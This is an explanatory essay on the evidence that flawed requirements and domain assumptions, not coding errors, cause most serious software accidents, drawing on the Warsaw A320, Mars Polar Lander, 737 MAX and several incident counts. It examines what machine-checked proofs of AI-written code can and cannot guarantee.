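# Do Wrong Requirements Cause Most Serious Software Failures? The Evidence, and What It Means for AI That Writes and Proves Code

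## Requirements, specifications and what a proof can show

Software can fail because a programmer's mistake makes the code depart from what its designers asked for. It can also fail while doing exactly what they asked, because they asked for the wrong thing, left something out, or misjudged the conditions it would run in. Many safety engineers, including Nancy Leveson of MIT, hold that serious accidents come mostly from wrong or missing requirements and rarely from faulty code. This claim bears on a recent proposal that people write only a precise statement of what a program should do, while AI writes the code and a proof that the code complies with the statement.

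A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument that a proof-checking program has accepted step by step. It is a strong guarantee because it covers every input the specification allows for, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. But a program can still go wrong even if it provably meets its specification.

### The world, the machine and the boundary between them

Answering the question requires some vocabulary from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out and records what a system should achieve. The software engineer Michael Jackson did much to settle that vocabulary, and one of his examples is a lift.

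The customer for a lift wants it to come when somebody presses the button. That is a requirement, a condition that people want to hold in the world. Jackson (1997) points out in *The meaning of requirements* that one can state it without mentioning a computer. The computer has no direct access to the lift car. It interacts with the building only through a few signals, such as a motor switch that it controls and a sensor at each floor that it reads. A specification states how the software must behave in terms of these signals, for instance "when the sensor at the requested floor comes on, switch the motor off". A formal specification states this in a mathematical language, so that a proof can refer to it.

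Domain assumptions are claims about the world outside the software, and they link the specification to the requirement. In Jackson's lift, a floor's sensor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore stops a rising car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the equipment wears until the car coasts 12 inches, the same software leaves passengers a step of almost four inches.

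Jackson uses two terms from grammar to distinguish these statements. A requirement is in the optative mood (it expresses a wish) and a domain assumption is in the indicative (it claims a fact). People can negotiate a requirement, but agreeing on a domain assumption doesn't make it true. The assumption has to hold once the system is running, which can be hard to predict because a new system often changes the habits of the people around it.

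Pamela Zave and Jackson set out how the pieces fit together in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), the paper in which, by Zave's account, their joint framework matured. Write R for the requirement, D for the domain assumptions and S for the specification. The relation is

D, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that what stands on the right follows by logic from what stands on the left. Jackson stresses that R must follow with no further knowledge of the environment. Whatever the argument needs from the world, somebody has to have written into D.

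A second relation concerns the program. Write P for the program and C for a description of the computer that runs it:

C, P ⊢ S

Verification checks this second relation, that the program meets its specification. Validation checks that meeting the specification would give people what they need. The two relations together imply that a correct program, running on a sound computer in a world that matches D, brings about R.

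A proof of the program establishes the second relation. The first is also a matter of logic, and a proof checker can confirm it too if people write R and D in a formal language. No proof can establish that D is true, or that R is what people wanted. Martyn Thomas, who founded a company that builds software by formal methods, makes the same distinction in a comment in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014). He writes that developers should state the properties they claim for a system and supply evidence that it has them. Whether those properties are enough in the real world is, he writes, "a different issue" for the system's owner, operator or regulator.

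### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Jackson used the aircraft's braking logic as an example in a 1995 book, and van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* identifies the assumption that fails in that example.

Reverse thrust turns part of an engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft after touchdown. In flight it could be disastrous, so the control system keeps the reversers locked until its sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. In simplified form:

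- **Requirement (R).** The pilot can use reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- **First domain assumption (D1).** The wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- **Second domain assumption (D2).** The wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- **Third domain assumption (D3).** The reversers are unlocked if and only if the software's "enable" signal is on.
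- **Specification (S).** The software turns the "enable" signal on if and only if it is receiving wheel pulses.

We can derive R from S by substitution. By D3, we can replace "the enable signal is on" with "the reversers are unlocked". By D2, we can replace "receiving wheel pulses" with "the wheels are turning", and by D1, we can replace that with "the aircraft is moving on the runway". Every step is valid, and a programmer can implement S and prove the code correct against it without knowing anything about aircraft.

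On a flooded runway a tyre can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without gripping, so the wheel does not spin up. The aircraft is then moving on the runway while its wheels are not turning, and D1 is false. The software receives no pulses and keeps the enable signal off, as S requires, so reverse thrust does not engage when the pilot pulls the lever. The proof that the program meets S still holds.

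The "if and only if" in R combines two requirements: reverse thrust must never work in the air, and it must always work on the ground. Aquaplaning violates only the second. If the specifiers had written only the first, they would have needed only half of D1 (if the wheels are turning, the aircraft is on the runway), which was true. The proofs would have succeeded from true assumptions and the written requirement would have been satisfied, but the aircraft would still have lacked reverse thrust when the crew needed it. An analyst would then have blamed the same physical event on a missing requirement instead of a false assumption.

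The simplified example differs from the official account on one point. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers would deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. They did not depend on wheel rotation. The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wing after landing to destroy its lift, would extend if both shock absorbers were compressed or if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The wheel brakes also had a wheel-speed condition. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers or the reversers.

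So a different assumption failed for the reversers: that an aircraft on the runway rests its weight on both main legs. The crew had heard warnings of windshear (a sudden change of wind) and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, and the limit was 10. They banked to the right against the crosswind, and the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left leg registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, about five seconds after the crew had selected full reverse.

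In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), the aerodynamicist Clive Leyman explains why the wait was so long. He estimates that the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes when the nosewheel came down at 149 knots. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes needed to put 6.3 on each of the two legs. He calculates that the braking sequence would have started about four seconds late even with the wings level. Raising the spoilers would have put the weight onto the wheels, but the spoilers could not rise until the wheels were carrying that weight or had spun up, and Leyman argues that aquaplaning prevented the spin-up. The water may therefore have delayed the reversers indirectly, by delaying the spoilers.

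Leyman also describes the logic differently. In his version, a single main wheel on the ground, turning at the equivalent of 72 knots, would have released the reversers too. If he is right, aquaplaning directly blocked the reversers, and the textbook example is closer to the truth. The Main Commission's version deserves more weight. It states the strut condition twice in the same terms, in its description of the aircraft and in its findings.

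In either version, the control system seems to have worked as designed. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and their second-by-second table shows the spoilers fully up two seconds after the left leg registers contact and the reversers beginning to move about a second later. This does not settle whether a faulty assumption caused the crash. The Commission put the crew's decisions first and said the aircraft's design features also affected their actions, though it recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override. Leyman found several changes that would each have kept the aircraft on the runway. It would have stopped after 2,745 metres with a trigger that needed only one main leg and the nose leg, after 2,225 metres if air and ground speed had been kept within the limits of Lufthansa's manual, and after about 2,350 metres without aquaplaning. He concluded that "it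 is not profitable to try to isolate a single item". Warsaw is good evidence that correct software can be involved in an accident, but much weaker evidence about how to apportion the blame.

### Where errors enter

The table uses the two relations to list where mistakes can get in. The right-hand column shows whether a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification would cover a mistake there.

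| Place | Example | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Nobody writes down that reverse thrust must work on a flooded runway | No |
| Domain assumption | "An aircraft on the runway has its weight on both main legs" | No |
| Specification | It calls for opening valve V where the plant needs valve W | No, though a separate proof can check it against a formally written requirement and assumptions |
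| Code | The program unlocks the reversers with one leg compressed, although its specification demands two | Yes |
| Tools and hardware | A faulty compiler, processor or proof checker | No, unless somebody has verified these too |

The valve example comes from a message by Jackson that Ladkin and Sieker reproduce. He adds a harder case there, in which software must satisfy two requirements whose combination nobody has properly understood. An attempt at a proof will expose the conflict if the requirements contradict each other, because no program can meet both. But the proof still succeeds if the requirements are compatible and together produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

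The last row of the table is also an assumption about the physical world, but a much safer one than the others. Jackson observes that engineers have built computers so carefully that a programmer can, for practical purposes, rely on the manual's description of what each instruction does. Nobody has made runways or passengers that predictable. Even the terms in a formal specification can fail to match the things they stand for. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. To a proof checker, a term like "ValveShut" is only a symbol, and a person has to make sure that it refers to the valve. Jackson recommends writing an informal rule for recognising the thing each such term names. He concedes that these rules are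 never perfect, and that a claim about the whole system can be no more accurate than they are.

Computer scientists have long disagreed about whether programmers can leave requirements to somebody else. In 1989 Edsger Dijkstra proposed placing a formal specification between the program and the world, so that each could be dealt with separately. Jackson answered in *Engineering and Software Engineering* that the two are inseparable. The developers of a radiotherapy system, for example, must consider how staff position patients and what the equipment actually does. The proposal to have people write specifications while AI writes code and proofs adopts Dijkstra's separation, at least as a division of labour. Hoare (1996), a pioneer of program proof, thought that extra effort is most worthwhile at the very start of a project, in studying the requirements and how the product relates to the environment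 where people will use it.

The importance of the uncovered rows depends partly on how often serious failures begin there and how often they begin in the code. The other question is what follows if AI makes the covered row easy to prove, while people remain responsible for saying what they want and for being right about the world.

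## The argument from accident investigations that requirements are usually at fault

In 2020, after nearly 40 years in the field, Nancy Leveson said that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She had examined hundreds of these accidents and found none in which the software wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Where people blamed the program's logic, she always traced the flaw to inadequate requirements. She concluded that formal verification would not have prevented any of these accidents.

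Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* uses a broad category of flawed requirements, which includes any wrong or incomplete assumptions about the equipment the software controls and any conditions nobody provided for. Her "requirements" therefore include specifications and domain assumptions. She also describes three ways "correct" software can be unsafe: the specified behaviour may be dangerous, the requirements may omit something that safety depends on, or the program may do something harmful beyond what anyone specified. Some engineers would call the last of these a coding error.

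The claim is one expert's summary of the cases she has studied, not a systematic count of the kind other researchers have attempted. But she also gives reasons to expect the pattern.

### How correct software can cause an accident

Leveson starts from the control loop, in which a controller (a person, a computer or both) compares the state of a physical process with its goals and sends commands to actuators, such as valves or motors. Sensors then report the result. The controller relies on a model of the process, such as a pilot's idea of what the aircraft is doing or the values a program holds in memory. If the model does not match the real process, a command that suits the model can be disastrous. Leveson considers this mismatch the most common cause of accidents in which a controller acts unsafely. In one of her examples, a program's model shows an aircraft in a stall (a loss of lift when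 the wing meets the air at too steep an angle) when it is flying normally. The program commands a stall recovery, which endangers the aircraft.

None of this requires a programming mistake. If the designers specified that a certain sensor reading means a stall, a program that treats that reading as a stall is correct. The error is in the rule for interpreting the sensor, which is part of the specification.

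Testing and proof both check software against its requirements, so neither will find an error in the requirements themselves. Engineers can check a specification against a higher-level statement of what the system should do, but Leveson argues that this only shifts the problem, because the higher-level statement may be wrong too. She adds that formal methods can show only that two formal models are consistent, and that nobody has a complete mathematical model of a complex physical system. Simulators don't solve this either, because their builders can include only the conditions they thought of.

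This reasoning affects how to read her "none". Developers of safety-critical software usually test their code heavily against its requirements. Better testing of this kind leaves fewer coding errors to cause accidents, but it doesn't catch errors in the requirements themselves. A high share of requirements errors among accidents could therefore mean that existing checks catch most coding errors, and would not show that programmers rarely make them.

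The last part of the argument is that components can each work correctly and still interact dangerously. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in which one valve admits a catalyst and another lets cooling water into a condenser. The danger is catalyst in the reactor with no water flowing. Both valves and the computer can work perfectly, yet the plant is unsafe if the program opens the catalyst valve first. Nobody would find the rule that water must come first by studying either valve alone, because it is a rule about the whole plant. She argues that engineers can start from a hazard of the whole system and work down to what each part must do, but they can't show that a system is safe by showing that each part is. A second computer doesn't help if both run the same flawed design. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the main and backup computers both shut down, as designed, on the same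 unexpected input.

Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five losses from 1996 to 1999, including Ariane 5. It says, more cautiously than her later "none", that in most cases the components operated according to their specifications and their combined behaviour was disastrous. Two of the five fit that later claim poorly, since one involved data in English units where the specification called for metric and the other involved a constant that an engineer had entered wrongly. Leveson also found similar organisational failings behind all five, including complacency, unclear responsibility and poor communication. Poor communication can leave a requirement unwritten, because the people who know how the equipment behaves are often not the people who specify or write the software.

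### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had omitted telemetry during the descent, so the investigators had to work from the design, the code and ground tests. In *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000), the review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, concluded that the probable cause was software shutting down the descent engines too early. The board could not rule out other failures but had "little doubt" about this one.

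Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might overturn. The legs unfolded earlier, about 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the movement could make a sensor briefly signal touchdown. This false signal appeared in most tests and lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average.

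The program read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two touchdown readings in a row as a landing. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always register as one. JPL reconstructed what would have happened next:

1. As a leg unfolds, its sensor gives two touchdown readings in a row, and the program sets a stored flag to "true".
2. The false signal dies away and the sensor reads correctly again, but nothing sets the flag back to "false".
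3. About a minute later, the radar detects that the lander is 40 metres above the surface. The program checks for a stuck sensor by looking at the two latest readings, finds them normal and marks the sensor as good.
4. The flag is true, the sensor is good and the program now has permission to act on a touchdown, so it stops the engines.

The lander would then have fallen the last 40 metres and hit the surface at 20 metres per second or slightly more. Engineers on the next Mars lander fixed the logic by adding one line that resets the flag before the program evaluates each new pair of readings. They also unfolded that lander's legs twice at Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one leg produced a false signal that would have shut down the engines under the old code.

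JPL describes the fault as a software error, whereas Leveson attributes it to requirements that did not describe the false signals. Both accounts have some basis in how the project developed its requirements. Engineers first wrote requirements for the whole spacecraft, then based a software requirements specification on them. The table paraphrases the requirements on touchdown.

| System requirements | Software requirements |
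|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander enters the atmosphere | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
| Do not begin to use the sensor data until 12 metres (later 40 metres) above the surface | *No counterpart* |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore any that has failed | On enabling touchdown detection, mark as bad any sensor that reads "touchdown" twice in a row |
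| Decide that the lander has touched down on two consecutive readings from one sensor | Generate the landing event on two consecutive "touchdown" readings from any good sensor |

The missing rule was meant to protect against faulty sensors and momentary signals. JPL suggests that without it, the software designers may have seen no need to reset the flag at 40 metres. They had a reason to start reading the sensors early, because keeping the processor's workload constant avoided problems that earlier missions had encountered. One of their own rules also provided for checking the touchdown state before detection was enabled.

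Even the system-level rule did not mention false signals from the legs. Some of the project's engineers had evidence of these signals from a test on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code without considering them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there.

Later tests missed the fault too. The unit tests checked only the written software requirements, and the relevant one was missing. Testers did try a sensor that was stuck on permanently, and the program handled it properly, which gave the engineers some confidence in the logic. In June 1998 they unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but they had wired the sensors wrongly, so they could not see the response. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the deployment. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts listed a premature touchdown signal among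 the possible failures, but an account of the software from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, satisfied them. An engineer found the fault while testing the next lander, after pressing a button that simulated touchdown too soon. The program cut the engines even though the engineer had already released the button.

The code seems to have met the software requirements in the table. It generated the landing event from two consecutive readings by a sensor it had marked as good, and no rule limited how old those readings could be. A proof that the code met those requirements could therefore have succeeded.

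Whether the code violated the system requirements depends on what "use" means. If the rule forbids any reading taken above 40 metres from influencing the shutdown, the code broke it, and an attempted proof would have failed and led the engineers to the flag. If the rule only forbids stopping the engines above 40 metres, the code obeyed it, and a proof would have succeeded for a program that destroys the lander. Anyone writing the rule in a formal language would have had to choose between these interpretations. The first is safer, but someone who didn't know about the false signals would have had less reason to choose it.

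A proof linking the software specification to the real requirement might have helped more. The requirement was that the engines stop only after touchdown, and the proof would have needed the domain assumption that a sensor never gives two touchdown readings in a row while its leg is in the air. A proof checker would have accepted that false assumption, but writing it down might have prompted somebody to ask the engineers who had tested the legs whether it was true.

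The Mars Polar Lander failure thus only partly supports Leveson's argument. One project document contained a rule that could have saved the lander, but the team left it out of another. Formal methods are well suited to catching that kind of omission if people write both documents formally and check one against the other.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software more clearly did what its designers specified. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Before both crashes, a function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

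The US accident investigator describes the function in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and together with their redesigned housings they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was high. (The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.) Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. As delivered, it worked as follows:

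- MCAS became active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed.
- It then moved the stabiliser to bring the nose down, and moved it back when the measured angle fell below the threshold.
- The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they had used the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

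The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but an error in one was enough to activate MCAS. The US regulator, the FAA (2020), also notes that each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands added up. Eventually the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated, read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS commanded the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few commands. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees above the right. That crew appears to have used the cutout switches, which disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. But the aircraft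 remained out of trim, so the pilots still had to pull hard to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the motor was responding to the pilots' trim switches again. Five seconds after their last input, MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The flight recorders provide some evidence that the code followed its specification. On both flights, MCAS issued a new nose-down command about five seconds after the pilots finished correcting the previous one, which is the specified interval. The angle of attack was dangerously high in the software's model but not in the real aircraft, and MCAS issued the command that suited the model. This is almost exactly Leveson's example of the false stall.

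Boeing's engineers classified MCAS activating without cause as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be. The engineers assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. They also assumed that pilots would immediately re-trim the aircraft and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

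Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. In the accidents, that reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The crews had to find the stabiliser problem among these warnings. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing relied on FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, and that the Lion Air pilots took longer.

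The assumptions had some basis. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different Lion Air crew faced the same sensor fault. After several nose-down commands, they used the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely. But they did not respond immediately either, and a design that is safe only if every crew reacts quickly needs better evidence than Boeing had. The official Indonesian report on the crash is KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). World of Aviation quotes the investigation's finding that, under these incorrect assumptions, reliance on a single sensor "met all certification requirements".

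So a mistaken assumption about people had helped to produce an error in the specification. Before the aircraft could fly again, the FAA required changes to MCAS, mostly to what the software should do. The revised function compares the readings from both sensors. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it stops moving the stabiliser before the pilots lose the control they need to keep the aircraft level.

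One item on the FAA's list is different. Boeing had intended every MAX to display an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. A proof would have exposed this fault if the specification for the display software called for the alert on every aircraft. If the specification already tied the alert to the option, the proof would have succeeded with the alert still missing from aircraft without the indicator.

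A proof that the MCAS code met its original specification would have shown that it moved the stabiliser whenever the rules called for it, even when the sensor was wrong. Formal analysis could have revealed more if somebody had asked whether repeated commands could move the stabiliser so far that the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column. The original rules allowed this, so an attempt to prove it impossible would have failed. After the accidents, the FAA required that MCAS be unable to move the stabiliser that far. Boeing had assumed that the pilots would deal with the problem after the first command, which left little reason to ask about repeated ones.

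## What the counts of incidents and defects found

Counting failures makes a claim like Leveson's easier to check. Researchers choose a set of failures, ask the same question about each one and publish the totals, so others can dispute individual cases. Four such counts concern safety-critical systems. They range from counts of industrial accidents to counts of errors that testers caught before launch, and their definitions of a requirements error differ.

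### Control systems in British industry

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents in which a control system failed. A control system runs or guards a machine or plant, and it need not contain software. The analysis appears in the second edition of HSE's booklet *Out of control* (2003), but it is unchanged from the 1995 edition, so the incidents are at least that old.

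FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) reports that the booklet describes 12 incidents at length and summarises another 22. They include a fatal crushing, an amputation, gas releases, an acid spillage and a drilling rig that listed. HSE gave each incident a primary cause, named after the stage of the system's life at which things went wrong. ("Commissioning" is the stage at which a system enters service.)

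| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The numbers of incidents are the whole numbers closest to the published percentages, and they add up to 34.

With so few incidents, luck matters a good deal. Suppose the 34 were a random sample of all control-system failures. Write p for the observed share (15/34, or 0.441), n for the number of incidents (34) and z for 1.96, the value that goes with 95% confidence. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, then gives the range of true shares that fit the data:

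(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This comes to (0.498 ± 0.176) ÷ 1.113, so inadequate specification could account for roughly 29% to 61% of such failures.

The sample was also not random, so the real uncertainty is wider than that. HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness, and used incidents in which somebody could have prevented an obvious defect. An editor choosing such cases has reason to prefer those with a clear lesson, such as a failure to specify what should happen if the guard was open.

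The comparison between specification and implementation is somewhat more reliable than the 44% figure. Specification accounted for 15 incidents and implementation for 5. If the two were equally common, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. This again assumes a random sample, but only a strong bias in how the cases were chosen could have reversed the ratio.

"Changes after commissioning" is harder to interpret, because an engineer may make a change badly or may correctly make a requested change whose effects nobody had thought through. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a study by the US medical regulator, the FDA, of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of the recalls, and in 192 of those, almost 80%, the defect was introduced during software maintenance. That figure doesn't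 show whether the requirements or the code were wrong.

Giving each incident one primary cause also hides other causes. In September 2004 a software failure at an air traffic control centre in California cut off all voice contact between controllers and aircraft. According to the National Research Council, a countdown timer had reached zero and shut the system down. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about the bug and was already distributing a correction. In the meantime it had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days, but they had not done so. The backup then failed within a minute. An investigator could classify this incident under implementation, operation and maintenance, or the design of the backup. HSE also recorded secondary causes, but the well-known percentages leave them out.

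### Errors that testers caught on Voyager and Galileo

Robyn Lutz of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory avoided some of these problems by studying errors that never caused an accident. Her 1993 paper covers software errors that engineers found during the integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Colyer summarises it in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. Lutz classed 209 errors as safety-related, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

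She traced the errors back in three steps:

1. **The program fault.** What is wrong with the software? It might, for instance, accept a sensor reading that is physically impossible.
2. **The human error.** What mistake led to that fault? Perhaps the programmer did not know that the sensor could produce such a reading.
3. **The process flaw.** What made the mistake likely? Perhaps nobody had documented how the hardware behaves, or the hardware and software teams rarely spoke.

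Lutz first sorted the faults into four kinds. In a behavioural fault, a function is present but does not meet the requirements. Behavioural faults made up 52% of the safety-related faults on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. An operating fault is a missing operation, often a check on whether incoming data are reasonable. A conditional fault is nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit, and 73% of conditional faults were safety-related. An interface fault is an incorrect interaction with another part of the system.

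In the second step, the main human cause of the behavioural, operating and conditional faults was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. The main cause of the interface faults was overwhelmingly miscommunication between a development team and other groups, often between software developers and systems engineers. The first step alone would therefore be misleading, because it makes about half of these dangerous errors look like departures from the requirements, for which programmers would probably be blamed. In the third step, the most common flaw behind the behavioural, operating and conditional faults was a requirement nobody had identified.

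So the same error can count as an implementation error at the first step and a requirements error at the second. This matters for program proof, because a proof could have caught some of the errors that Lutz traces to requirements. Colyer reports that missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements, and a proof would not have caught those. In many of the others, somebody presumably misread an existing requirement. If someone had written that requirement correctly in a formal language, an attempt to prove that the code met it would have failed.

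The study's most persuasive evidence is a comparison within the two projects. Safety-related errors tended to originate in inadequate requirements, whereas other errors more often came from design. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications were also more than twice as likely to be associated with safety-related functional faults as with other functional faults. The same teams made both groups of errors and the same researcher classified them, so a general tendency to blame requirements would not easily explain the difference.

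The timing of the tests limits what we can conclude from the 209 errors. Integration testing begins when engineers put finished parts together, and programmers had normally tested each part by then. As with Leveson's accidents, that earlier testing had probably already removed many of the coding errors. The 209 errors show which dangerous errors survive until late in development, but later tests removed them before launch, and accidents come from errors that survive those tests too.

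Lutz also cited Leveson's 1991 list of assumptions about control systems that often turn out to be false. One was that developers can realistically predict the conditions in which the software will run, including transients, which are brief and misleading signals. The Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal was a transient. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) describes engineers still discovering requirements after deployment.

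Some people make a much stronger claim, that "over 90%" of safety-critical software errors come from requirements, and they tend to credit a JPL study. They probably mean Lutz's, but nothing in Colyer's account of her results supports that figure. Lorraine Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* cites Lutz only for the finding that safety-related errors arise "most commonly" from requirements. Counting every misunderstanding and every failure of communication between teams as a requirements error might bring the share closer to 90%, but the figure deserves no weight without a source that shows how the errors were counted.

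### Aerospace incidents from 1962 to 2023

Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, worked with two assessment teams to compile 55 incidents in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused a death, the loss of a mission, a lesser loss or a serious close call. About 90% come from aerospace, including 31 from spacecraft, and the rest are well-known medical and commercial cases. Seven of the incidents killed people, and 19 destroyed a vehicle or ended a mission.

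Prokop included an incident only if, in hindsight, someone could have written the software differently and got a better outcome. She remarks that in all 55 cases one could argue that "the software performed exactly as programmed". Her categories describe where the problem appeared, and she deliberately leaves the root causes to later work.

The figure most relevant to requirements is that 40% of the incidents involved an absence of code. For each of the 55 incidents, the teams asked, "Could the problem have been averted by adding some code?" and they answered yes for 22. Prokop calls the judgement subjective and notes that it is far easier to know what to add after an accident than before one.

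The paper separately counted errors that fell under traditional computer science or were simply poor programming, from mistyped keywords to subtler faults such as a race condition (a result that depends on which of two processes finishes first). Their share is 16% in the paper's abstract, but 18% in its results section and in NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023), a technical bulletin on the same data. The list of incidents supports the higher figure, since it marks ten of the 55 as errors of this kind.

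The two categories leave a large remainder. Going through the list incident by incident gives this breakdown:

| How the teams classified it | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Adding code could have averted it | 21 |
| Programming error | 9 |
| Both of these | 1 |
| Neither, and the error lay in the code or its logic | 11 |
| Neither, and the error lay in stored data | 6 |
| Neither, and the error came in with a command | 6 |
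| Neither, and the error came in from a sensor | 1 |

The 11 incidents in the fourth row could be errors of either kind. In one, a radiotherapy planning system produced lethal doses when users entered data counterclockwise. The programmers may have departed from a sound specification, or the specification may never have mentioned direction. A proof that the code met its specification could have helped only in the first case, and the study did not examine the root causes that would show which case it was.

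Counting every incident outside the programming category as a requirements error would give 45 of 55, or 82%. A stricter count would include only the 22 cases of missing code, minus any that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The teams judged nine incidents to be such "unknown-unknowns", all among the 22, which leaves 13, or 24%. Other definitions could give any figure in between.

Prokop hesitates to equate missing code with missing requirements. She thinks requirements documents are in practice much less detailed than they would need to be to prevent many of these errors. Her example is the F-22 fighter, whose computers crashed in 2007 when the aircraft crossed the international date line on its first overseas deployment. Somebody could have written a requirement that calculations must allow for crossing the line, but she asks whether a realistic test would have been a better way to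 find the problem. If the requirement was to navigate correctly anywhere on Earth, it was complete and the code failed to meet it. A formal specification that required this everywhere, including at the date line, would have exposed the fault.

Several individual classifications are open to dispute:

- **Ariane 5 (1996).** The teams call it a programming error that extra code would not have averted. The fault was an unprotected conversion of a number into a format too small to hold it, and a protective check is extra code. Leveson, by contrast, treats the shutdown as designed behaviour.
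- **Mars Climate Orbiter (1999).** Data in English units departed from a metric specification that was right, yet the incident falls outside the programming category because the teams treated it as an error in data.
- **Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019).** The teams count it among the nine that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Yet simulating the false sensor reading was hardly beyond Boeing's means.

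The total number of incidents has also changed. NASA training slides from 2022 refer to 42. An earlier edition of the study, *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop 2023), used 47 and classified 30% of them, or about 14, as involving missing code, based on the same question. The later edition added eight incidents, and the number with missing code also rose by eight. If the longer list contains all of the shorter one, either every new incident involved missing code or the teams reclassified some of the old ones.

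Two other results depend less on that question, and the first concerns sensors. The teams traced eight incidents to unexpected sensor input and judged that extra code could have averted seven of them. Besides the Mars Polar Lander and the 737 MAX, these include a Qantas flight in 2008 on which spikes in sensor data made an Airbus pitch down, seriously injuring 12 people. In each of the seven, the software had no adequate response to a reading its designers had not allowed for. These look like false domain assumptions about what readings a sensor can produce, and they are the clearest support in the data for Leveson's account of how correct software causes accidents.

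The second concerns errors that come from outside the program. Fifteen of the 55 incidents, or 27%, began in stored data or in a command from an operator. An Airbus A400M crashed on a test flight in 2015, killing four people, because software parameters had gone missing during installation. A proof about the program would normally assume that such data is correct. It would help only if someone had thought to make the specification require the program to check the data.

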